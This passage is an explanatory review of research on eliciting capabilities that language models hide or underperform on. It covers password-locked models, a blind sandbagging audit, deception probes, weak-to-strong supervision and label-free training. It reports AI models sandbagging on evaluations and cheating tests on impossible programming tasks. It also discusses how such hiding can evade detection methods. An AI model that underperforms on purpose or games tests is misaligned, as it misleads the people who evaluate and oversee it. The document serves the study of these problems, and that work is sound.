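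In all these tests, the researchers had locked both the subject they trained on and the subjects they tested. In one variation, they did not deliberately lock one subject, to see whether demonstrations from it would restore the model's abilities more easily. The lock spread to that subject anyway, and training on it took about as many examples as usual. Because the model was underperforming there too, the experiment doesn't show what happens when the demonstrations come from a subject in which the model already does its best. An auditing exercise described below tested that case, and the demonstrations failed.

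### Training with a score but no demonstrations

Reward-only training is for evaluators who can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In each of the 50 rounds of expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, an automatic check marked every attempt right or wrong, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64. In another method, direct preference optimisation, the model attempted each problem twice and the researchers trained it to favour the better attempt. They could not use pairs in which both attempts failed.

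These methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors if the locked model sometimes succeeded at the start. In mathematics, the models that imitated a one-billion-parameter model found few correct solutions and improved much less. Training generally failed when the locked model produced random tokens.

The method can stop working abruptly when successes are rare. Fifty rounds of 640 attempts make 32,000 in total. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99999³²⁰⁰⁰, or about 27 per cent, so nearly three runs out of four would produce no successes for training to reinforce.

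| Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes in 32,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success in the first round | Chance of at least one success in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 47% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 6% | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.06% | 3% |

A single success may also teach the model very little, because the other 63 attempts kept from its round would be failures, picked at random since all failures have the same score. At odds of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 attempts, or nearly 470 rounds, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing even one success.

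The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard and that the model's chances don't change during training. In practice, success on easier problems can improve the model enough to solve some harder ones, which is how the successful runs built up from a few lucky answers. The number of attempts is harder to get around when people have to grade them. If an expert needs ten minutes for each attempt, 32,000 attempts take more than 5,300 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work.

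In the programming task, Greenblatt and colleagues also tried replacing the right-or-wrong mark with a rating from another language model, which is easier to obtain. Training went faster but eventually made the code worse, because the highest-rated answers weren't always correct. Demonstrations of middling quality were more useful. Models trained first on a few of them and then on the reward often reached high scores in fewer steps than models trained on the reward alone.

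Even so, the setup made elicitation easier. The weak model had learned by imitating the strong one, so the locked behaviour still included attempts that the reward could reinforce. The researchers warn that a model that hides an ability for some other reason might never produce such an attempt.

### Harder locks and smaller datasets

Krasheninnikov took these results as slight evidence that sandbagging won't be a serious problem, especially where good demonstrations exist. Experiments with other kinds of lock give some reason for caution. In the 2024 study, the researchers also trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the password present from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that were locked after training, though the number was still small.

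A 2026 study, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, reduced the data needed further by changing activations instead of weights. The researchers recorded a model's activations on some questions with and without the password. They then found the direction that separated the two sets and set the activations along it to their value with the password. On eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. Five pairs of recordings were enough, and two were nearly enough. Recordings made on school science questions, rather than on the hidden subject, still recovered about 90 per cent of the hidden performance on a test of hazardous knowledge.

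But an evaluator of a real model has no password. When the researchers estimated the direction without it, recovery on the hazardous test fell to about 28 per cent. So a few examples are enough only if someone can first get the model to answer them honestly. The recordings also have to come from a model that hides its abilities in the same way. A direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost none of the hidden ability in a model trained to underperform.

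Fine-tuning sometimes works poorly. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested it on two password-locked Mistral models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Fine-tuning all the weights on correct demonstrations raised accuracy to only 28 and 18 per cent, while putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58 and 51 per cent. The researchers then trained only selected attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. They chose the heads whose activity became most detached from that of related heads when the model held back. Training these heads on as many demonstrations as full fine-tuning used gave about 52 per cent accuracy on both models.

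The demonstrations came from general-knowledge questions, but the makers of these two models had hidden hazardous knowledge, so the examples may have been too unlike it for ordinary fine-tuning to work. Examples from the same pool did work in the prompt, however, so the training procedure may be as much at fault as the data.

Niyigaba and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in a different setting, using models prompted to underperform. On one model, training the selected heads on four demonstrations beat full fine-tuning on sixteen. Full fine-tuning was also erratic. Over five runs, it brought another model to an average of 77 per cent on a set of science questions, plus or minus 32 points. An evaluator who ran the procedure only once could easily have had a bad run and reported a null result.

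A lock can resist nearly every method if researchers add a further stage of training that disrupts the model's internal representations whenever the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that neither changes to activations nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19 per cent of the gap on one such model, although the password still restored nearly the full ability. When Niyigaba and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on two models with this type of lock, it reached 58 per cent on one and 29 per cent on the other.

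### A blind audit of five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) differs from the experiments so far in that the testers did not know which models were hiding something. The researchers came from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify which ones did so and on which tests. The tests were reasoning puzzles, programming problems, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model explores a computer system to find hidden text.

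In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune on up to sixteen demonstrations per test, which a stronger model had written. The limit represented the few examples that people might be able to write by hand. The blue team's judgement counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for an underperforming model, or at 50 per cent or less for a benign one.

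| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, phase one | Blue team's probability, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on nearly everything | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperformed only on capture-the-flag | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
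| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the broad sandbagger. It had learned to copy a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Yew was a weak model that was not sandbagging, but the team expected better results from a model of its size and concluded that it was failing on purpose.

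Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the game's thresholds, and a model given a 49 per cent chance of sandbagging has hardly been cleared. The investigators did much better in an earlier trial round, where the models were simpler and had no distracting odd habits. They cleared all three benign models and caught one of the two sandbaggers, which had made mistakes no honest programmer would make, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two.

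### How the methods compared

Some of the following results come from the game, and others from experiments run afterwards, when everyone knew the answers. The later experiments are weaker evidence of what an investigator could have found under time pressure.

| Method | Cedar, broad underperformance | Oak, selective underperformance | Benign or unlocked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct demonstration of the tested task | Matched or beat its score with the password | Up about 35 points on capture-the-flag, after the game | Some also gained, by 10 points or more |
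| Demonstrations of other tasks | Large gains on most tests | No gain on capture-the-flag | The small reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning puzzles |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Deception probes | Higher readings on many tests | No useful signal | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Noise in the weights, after the game | Small gains on some tests | Unreliable | Unlocked versions often gained too |
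| Sparse autoencoders, after the game | Some suspicious features | Some suspicious features | A suspicious feature in the unmodified original model |

Training on one demonstration of the tested task was clearly the best method. The blue team took the stronger model's correct answer to one problem that was hard for the tested model, trained the tested model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest on the test. The team failed to catch Oak during the game only because it ran out of time to set up this training for tasks that involve tools.

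The method worked on both sandbaggers, and the blue team had earlier checked it on the two from the trial round. That makes four successes at most, too few to establish a high detection rate. A method that worked only 47 per cent of the time would succeed four times in a row about once in twenty. All four models were versions of the same Llama model, so they hardly count as independent trials.

### Why other tasks helped with one model and not the other

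One demonstration of a science answer raised Cedar's score by 17 points on capture-the-flag and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. A demonstration of a reasoning puzzle raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not change its capture-the-flag score.

Cedar answered like a weaker model on both science questions and capture-the-flag exercises, so training it on correct science answers weakened the habit everywhere. Oak held back only in capture-the-flag exercises where it had tools, so training on other tasks had no underperformance to correct, as in the collusion example.

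This also explains why transfer between subjects worked so well in the 2024 experiments. The model was holding back even in the subject that supplied the demonstrations, but a model hiding one dangerous ability would not need to hold back there.

The blue team drew the wrong conclusion from this result. It had rated Oak a probable sandbagger in phase one, but lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging after training on other tasks didn't improve Oak's capture-the-flag performance. When nobody can demonstrate a task or judge the results, Taylor and colleagues see little choice but to train on tasks that people can check, but this approach can fail, as it did with Oak.

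### Why benign models improved too

A single demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the blue team continued to suspect it. But the small reference model, which was known to be benign, also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. Ordinary models don't always do their best, and a good example may show them a better way to set out their reasoning or finish a task. The red team's own fine-tuning had also slightly weakened some benign models, and training could undo that damage. Keeping the best of several versions slightly inflates the measured gain, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

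On tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100 per cent for a simpler reason. The computer opponent always made the same moves in reply, so a model that had seen one successful game could replay it. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could play.

Oak's gain on capture-the-flag was also too large to be a measure of its hidden ability, because one demonstration apparently brought out or taught something more. The demonstration added about 35 points to Oak's score, whereas the password raised it only from 28 to 41 per cent. The larger gain would put Oak above even the original Llama model, which scored 56 per cent.

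Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train every model on the tested task. A developer who does this doesn't have to decide whether a model underperformed on purpose. But the training requires at least one good demonstration and a way to score the test.

### Methods that needed no demonstrations of the task

The other methods matter more to an evaluator who lacks even that. The blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, because a model that does badly on a test might be refusing covertly. Refusals nearly disappeared, but scores on most tests fell. Earlier researchers had reported success with this method, though often with training questions much closer to the tests. The sandbagging models in this game had learned to imitate a weaker model, and training against open refusals evidently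 didn't stop them from doing so.

Deception probes gave the best evidence in phase one. The blue team trained them on simple true and false statements, which each model read after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Across many tests, the readings were higher on Cedar than on the reference model. They were also higher when Cedar lacked the password than when it had it, although the blue team couldn't make that comparison during the game. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and had some reason not to. Baobab's double negatives raised the readings, as the red team had intended. Maple looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. In tic-tac-toe, the readings on Cedar tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered.

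After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes on examples of sandbagging, and these did about as well as the probes trained on false statements. Neither kind worked on Oak. A model can fail at capture-the-flag without stating anything false, so the probes trained on false statements may have had little to detect.

The researchers also tested noise injection, adapting a method from Tice and colleagues. They measured improvement as a model's best accuracy at any noise level divided by its accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. A model that scored 40 per cent without noise would therefore rise to 43.8 per cent in the first case and 41.5 per cent in the second. Chance alone typically moves a score on a 100-question test by about five points, so an evaluator couldn't tell from a single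 result whether a model was underperforming. Choosing the best noise level also tends to push the ratio above 1 even if noise has no effect. For models that were only told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2, so noise probably disrupts an instruction more easily than a trained habit.

Taylor and colleagues also tried existing sparse autoencoders for the Llama model from which Cedar and Oak came, but the results were inconclusive. Some of the most active features during tests had automatic descriptions that mentioned programming errors, hedging and refusal. But in the unmodified Llama model, the most active feature on the tests related to refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. A blue team might have wrongly concluded from this that the unmodified model was hiding abilities. The researchers remained divided over whether the method would have helped.

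### What planted abilities cannot show

In all these experiments, researchers knew roughly the best score an elicitation method could reach. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a locked model's performance with the password as the upper limit, because the password restores the original model almost perfectly. No such limit is known for an ability that arose by itself, so when a method raises a score from 30 to 50 per cent, the evaluator can't tell whether it recovered the whole ability or half of it.

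The tasks also had clear answers, and someone could demonstrate how to do them. Greenblatt and colleagues kept only the programming problems that GPT-4 could solve. The task closest to a matter of judgement was explaining faulty code, and they still scored each explanation by its similarity to a reference answer. An experimenter can imitate scarce data by withholding existing demonstrations. The experiments with Llama-7B's answers come closest to a task at which the model surpasses its teachers, but the researchers could still check the results. Taylor and colleagues likewise left out open-ended work such as research, where they expect sandbagging to be harder to detect.

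Password-locked models hide their abilities artificially, by following a simple rule that their makers trained into them. The makers also trained in the good performance, which makes it easy to elicit. A skill that a model learned from scattered text might be much less salient and need far more data to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about accidental underperformance than about deliberate sandbagging.

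Deliberate sandbagging could also be easier or harder to counter than the hiding in these tests. A model that sandbags deliberately might have to reason about when to fail, and investigators could catch it by reading that reasoning. But it might also recognise training, perform well during it and hold back again afterwards. Taylor and colleagues leave this second possibility as an open risk.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* tests a somewhat more natural kind of hiding. Instead of using a password, the researchers rewarded models for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. When the models only had to choose an answer, resetting the activations recovered 95 to 101 per cent of the gap in three model families. When a model wrote free-form answers, the method failed to recover the ability without spoiling the text in three of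 four runs.

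## Training on easier, weaker or harmless substitute data

Researchers have also tried substitute data on ordinary models, without first planting or hiding an ability. The substitutes include easier questions on the same subject, answers from a supervisor weaker than the model, and material from harmless subjects. In most of these experiments, the researchers had the real data but kept it out of training and used it to measure how far the substitute fell short.

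### Easy questions in place of hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy examples and then tested them on hard questions. The work is dated, since its main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, but later researchers still dispute its result. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems. A question could count as hard because it came from a higher school year, had a hard rating from an expert, or took more steps to answer. The models saw eight or ten examples in the prompt or trained on 160. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models equal numbers of hard examples, or none.

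They called their measure the supervision gap recovered:

(easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model gets 50 per cent right with no examples, 60 per cent with hard ones and 58 per cent with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80 per cent of the gap. In most of the tests the figure lay between 70 and 100 per cent.

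The share of the gap recovered fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples (for pupils aged about thirteen) recovered 74 per cent, and third-grade examples (aged about eight) recovered 57 per cent. The models probably learned more than how to lay out an answer, because the difficulty of the examples affected the results even when the format stayed the same.

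Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data. Hase and colleagues found that it often gave better results on a hard test if hard questions cost twice as much to label as easy ones, or if labellers got 20 per cent of the hard questions wrong but only 10 per cent of the easy ones. So an evaluator with a few doubtful demonstrations of a dangerous task might do better with reliable demonstrations of a simpler one.

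A recovery of 100 per cent means only that easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Both may have failed to bring out everything the model could do. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some of the test questions were in the pretraining data and that the models had memorised the answers.

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ignored human opinions of difficulty and ranked questions by how thousands of language models had answered them. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

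1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Researchers sorted each of six sets of questions into ten bins by difficulty, then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin and tested them on the others. On the difficulty scale, a model has an even chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability, and about a 27 per cent chance on one that is a unit harder. Training helped most in adjacent bins and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Across a wide gap, it sometimes left a model worse than no training at all.

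The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because people and models find different questions hard. When Kordi and colleagues compared human and model rankings of difficulty, they found that the questions at each human level were spread fairly evenly across the model-based bins. The "easy" examples in the earlier study therefore probably included many that models find hard. Some bins in the later study also held fewer than 80 questions, which is little training data.

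For an evaluator, an easy question is one that people can answer reliably, as in the earlier study's definition. But if transfer depends on difficulty for the model, the evaluator also needs to know how hard the real task is for the model, and they can't measure that without data on the real task.

The training method matters as well. Kordi and colleagues list one earlier study in which reinforcement learning on easy tasks alone could beat training on all of them, and another in which the hardest examples worked best. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Training on grade-school arithmetic and training on mathematics problems rated above 8 on a 9-point difficulty scale both produced large gains, and the final average scores differed by less than two points. A mixture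 of difficulties generally did better than either extreme. The easy problems may have worked partly because the teacher's feedback passed on some of the teacher's skill. Evaluators testing for an ability that no available teacher has would not get that help.

### Answers from a weaker supervisor

In the second approach, the questions are as hard as the real ones but the labels are unreliable. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 by letting a small model play the part of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure, which other researchers have since adopted, in three steps. First, the researchers train a small model on correct labels. Second, they have it label new examples and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Third, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.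 The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of the test right, and the large model gets 80 per cent after training on correct labels but 72 per cent after training on the small model's labels. Training on the small model's labels then recovers (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 60 per cent, of the gap.

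An evaluator without correct labels would not know the ceiling. If the ceiling were 95 per cent instead of 80, the same result would be a recovery of only 34 per cent.

The formula can also overstate the method's benefit, because it uses the weak supervisor's score as the baseline. Hase and colleagues point out that a strong model may do much better than that with no training. If the large model in the example already scored 70 per cent when simply asked, the weak labels added two points out of a possible ten, which is a recovery of 20 per cent by the measure used for easy examples.

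Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about ten million. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | About half, with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
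| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some closer ones | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | Training first on the replies themselves, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 points |

The good results came from tasks where the models needed little eliciting. On a sample of the language tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning them. Weak labels recovered the least performance on predicting people's preferences, which is the closest of the three kinds of task to judging a plan or an argument.

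Part of the loss came from the student learning some of its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap in ability was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell during training. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels. When the researchers used the weak labels to decide when to stop, the gain was only 5 points.

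Theoretical results are similar. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It also warns against training too long on weak labels. For one class of prediction problems, and under certain assumptions, it proves that the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This is useful to an evaluator, who can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, but checking the assumptions may require those answers.

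The size of the gap between supervisor and student matters most when a model is far more capable than its human supervisors. In image-recognition tests in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), recovery was high when the supervisor performed almost as well as the student could at its best, and fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. The chess results show the same pattern, but on the language tasks, larger students recovered more. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

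Pretraining text includes examples of people doing such language tasks well, so Burns and colleagues also tried a case without that help. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The newer model became considerably better than AlexNet. So weak labels can bring out an ability that a model has never seen anyone demonstrate, at least for naming what is in a picture.

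### Harmless neighbours of a restricted subject

An evaluator who isn't allowed to use material on a restricted subject can still train the model on open science or ordinary programming. In the experiments with locked models, training on one subject often restored performance in others, but those models had been underperforming in all of them. In an ordinary model, training can carry over only what the substitute and restricted subjects share, such as ways of reasoning or the habit of answering as well as it can. Facts specific to the restricted subject must already be in the model.

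In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models that lacked knowledge of areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, one on the full text and others on text with documents about these areas removed. A third group learned the facts, and the researchers then suppressed that knowledge with further training. They measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts.

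The researchers then trained the models on harmless text unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge soon came back, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Training on about 300 million tokens of text from the subject itself also had little success with the filtered models, which resisted it more than ten times as long as the suppressed models did. This is the clearest evidence that a harmless substitute can disturb whatever stops a model from expressing knowledge, sometimes even when the substitute is unrelated to the subject, but can't supply facts the model never learned.

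A model could score above chance on the multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a stricter version, which left out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and another version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

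The researchers also added documents full of false biology to the training of some filtered models. They expected this to make the models' ignorance more durable, but scores often went up. The false documents are unlikely to have taught the models true facts, and the researchers suspect that the text instead made them more familiar with biological language, and so better at guessing. Training a model on open biology could raise its score on a restricted topic in the same way, and an evaluator could then credit the model with knowledge it lacks.

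A model that doesn't know the facts may still be dangerous. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A test that finds no dangerous knowledge in a model's memory therefore doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities when the same model has a search tool or a library.

How much training on a neighbouring subject can reveal about a dangerous ability probably depends on what the ability consists of. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not from acquiring general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which need no precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, a specialised kind of security work may consist largely of programming skill that a model has already learned from public code, and practice on public code could bring much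 of it out. Training on a neighbouring subject would probably reveal less about a laboratory procedure that depends on a few unpublished details. A direct test would require training a model on the open subject and scoring it on the restricted one, so only people allowed to hold the restricted material could run it.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

A rise in a model's score after training leaves open whether the training elicited the ability or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell the two apart by how much information the model takes from the training data. Their measure is

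EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th answer just before it trains on that answer, L is the trained model's average loss on new examples, and the sum runs over the training set. With losses in bits, this counts how much the model still had to learn as it met each answer.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits after training on 1,000 examples. The first model's loss falls to 0.2 bits after one example, so its loss above the final level, summed over all the examples, is 1.8 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000 examples, averaging 0.9 bits above the final level, so its total is about 900 bits. The first model already knew the subject and only had to learn what was wanted, so training elicited an ability it already had. Training taught the second model that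 ability, even though both models had the same scores before and after.

Experiments support the distinction between eliciting a capability and teaching one. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and that in many cases a single example was enough to elicit much of what a model could do. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

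*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting between a few thousand and some tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, so the improvement they produce can hardly be a new body of knowledge.

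The line between eliciting a skill and teaching it is not fixed. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Long training on a neighbouring subject might do the same for a dangerous task, and the evaluator would then be measuring a more capable model than the one they were given to test. A small amount of substitute training is therefore safer than a large one for measuring what the model can do as it stands.

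Learning a format can also be mistaken for learning a subject. A model may score poorly at first only because it formats its answers wrongly, which training quickly corrects. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise counting only the loss on the answer itself.

Their measure doesn't solve the problem of missing data, because calculating it requires correct answers from the task in question. An evaluator can calculate it for the substitute and learn that the model already contained knowledge of school chemistry, but not what it contains about the restricted part. The evaluator then has only the score on the real test, if there is one, and similar changes in that score can have different causes.

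| State of the ability on the real task | Likely effect of training on a substitute | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and the model also underperforms on the substitute | The score rises | The new score passes for the model's limit |
| Present, but held back on the real task alone | No change | The ability seems absent |
| Absent, because the model never learned the facts | No change, or a rise from better guessing | A rise passes for hidden knowledge |
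| Absent, but the substitute teaches some of the component skills | The score rises with enough training | The model seems to have had the ability from the start |

If a model's score doesn't improve after training on substitute data, a record of its pretraining data would help evaluators tell whether the ability is well hidden or missing. O'Brien and colleagues could conclude that their models lacked the knowledge because they had filtered the pretraining text themselves, but an outside evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's account of what the text contained.

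### Tasks that nobody can mark

Some tasks have no real test either. Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that success on easily supervised tasks may then fail to carry over to these tasks without anyone noticing. They distinguish the true task from the training proxy, a related task that people can supervise. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that shows whether an AI model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two look alike, and a model that learned to predict the results might well come to understand what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could score just as high on the proxy by learning to predict flawed tests, and nobody could check the experiments it went on to design.

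The opposing view is that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of tasks, most of them checkable, will also improve models on tasks that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this view to an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Models already write well, for example, although no program can grade an essay. Hase and colleagues likewise took their results as a sign that supervising models on hard problems may be easier than people had thought.

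Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is the wrong example. People can tell good writing from bad even though its standards are hard to put into words, so developers can train directly on their judgements. The dispute is about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Hase and colleagues didn't test such tasks. They needed correct answers to mark the results, and they say their findings may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems.

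Yang, Fu and colleagues are also cautious in their August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They credit reinforcement learning with large gains in mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but find the progress hard to extend to open-ended tasks because reliable rewards are scarce. That difficulty concerns training directly on open-ended tasks, so it doesn't rule out that training on mathematics and code affects performance on them.

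Some evidence suggests that models that behave well on manageable tasks can behave badly on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible programming tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. The tests could expose the cheating on those tasks, which is not possible when nobody can mark the answer.

Experiments could partly test this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise training on tasks that only experts can judge, then having experts mark the results. They also suggest using finished research projects whose outcomes the experimenters know but which are too recent to be in the model's training data. Either design would show how far training on a proxy carries over when the supervisors can't follow the work, but only for tasks that somebody understands.

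## Training a model on its own labels and rewards

With any substitute task, the result may not carry over to the real one. Label-free training avoids this problem by using the real questions, with answers supplied by the model. It can work only if the model can answer more of them correctly than it ordinarily does, and if some feature of its answers, such as how well they agree with each other, indicates which are correct.

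### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that takes a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, and labels each one true or false. It works with a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

To score a set of labels D, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability,

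P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. If the labels track whether the arithmetic is right, for example, the model can predict a hidden one by checking the arithmetic. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares this sum to pseudo-likelihood, which statisticians use as a cheap stand-in for the probability of a whole set of values taken together.

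Labels are also easy to predict when they are all the same. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, I(D), to give the full score

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α is the weight on predictability. The rules about contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be true, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B can't be better than A.

Two thousand claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try, so the algorithm builds up a good one step by step:

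1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks a claim, which may be new or already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds likeliest in view of the rest.
3. If this contradicts another label, it tries every consistent combination for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has fallen by an amount Δ, it keeps the change only with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

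Early on, the search sometimes accepts a change that lowers its score, which helps it escape from a bad start. Wen and colleagues then put the finished labels in the model's prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

### Why labelling everything "true" loses

Suppose a model labels the answers to two questions, whether Paris or Lyon has more people and whether the Nile or the Thames is longer. Each question has one true answer and one false answer. The probabilities in this table are invented, but a model that knows some geography would probably rank the four labellings in this order.

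| Labels for Paris, Lyon, Nile, Thames | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| False, true, false, true (reversed) | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

Labelling everything "true" gives the most predictable labels, because a model that has seen three "true" labels will predict a fourth. It doesn't get the highest score because both pairs are then contradictory, and the formula counts each pair twice, once in each direction. The reversed labels are consistent, but the model predicts them poorly because it would have to infer that "true" means "false".

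The penalty is not always large enough. At α = 50, the weight Wen and colleagues started with, "all true" would score −14.3 in this example, higher than the −21.1 for the correct labels. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the algorithm repairs them directly. When each pair must have one "true" and one "false", the correct labels score best.

How much the rules matter depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the search almost always gave every example the same label on one dataset, but rarely did so on another. A rule that two answers to a question can't both be true still allows the search to label everything "false" if all the proposed answers can be wrong.

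### How good the labels were

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four tasks. In GSM8K verification, the model judges solutions to school arithmetic problems. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. In the fourth task, it reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and says which is more likely to be the man's.

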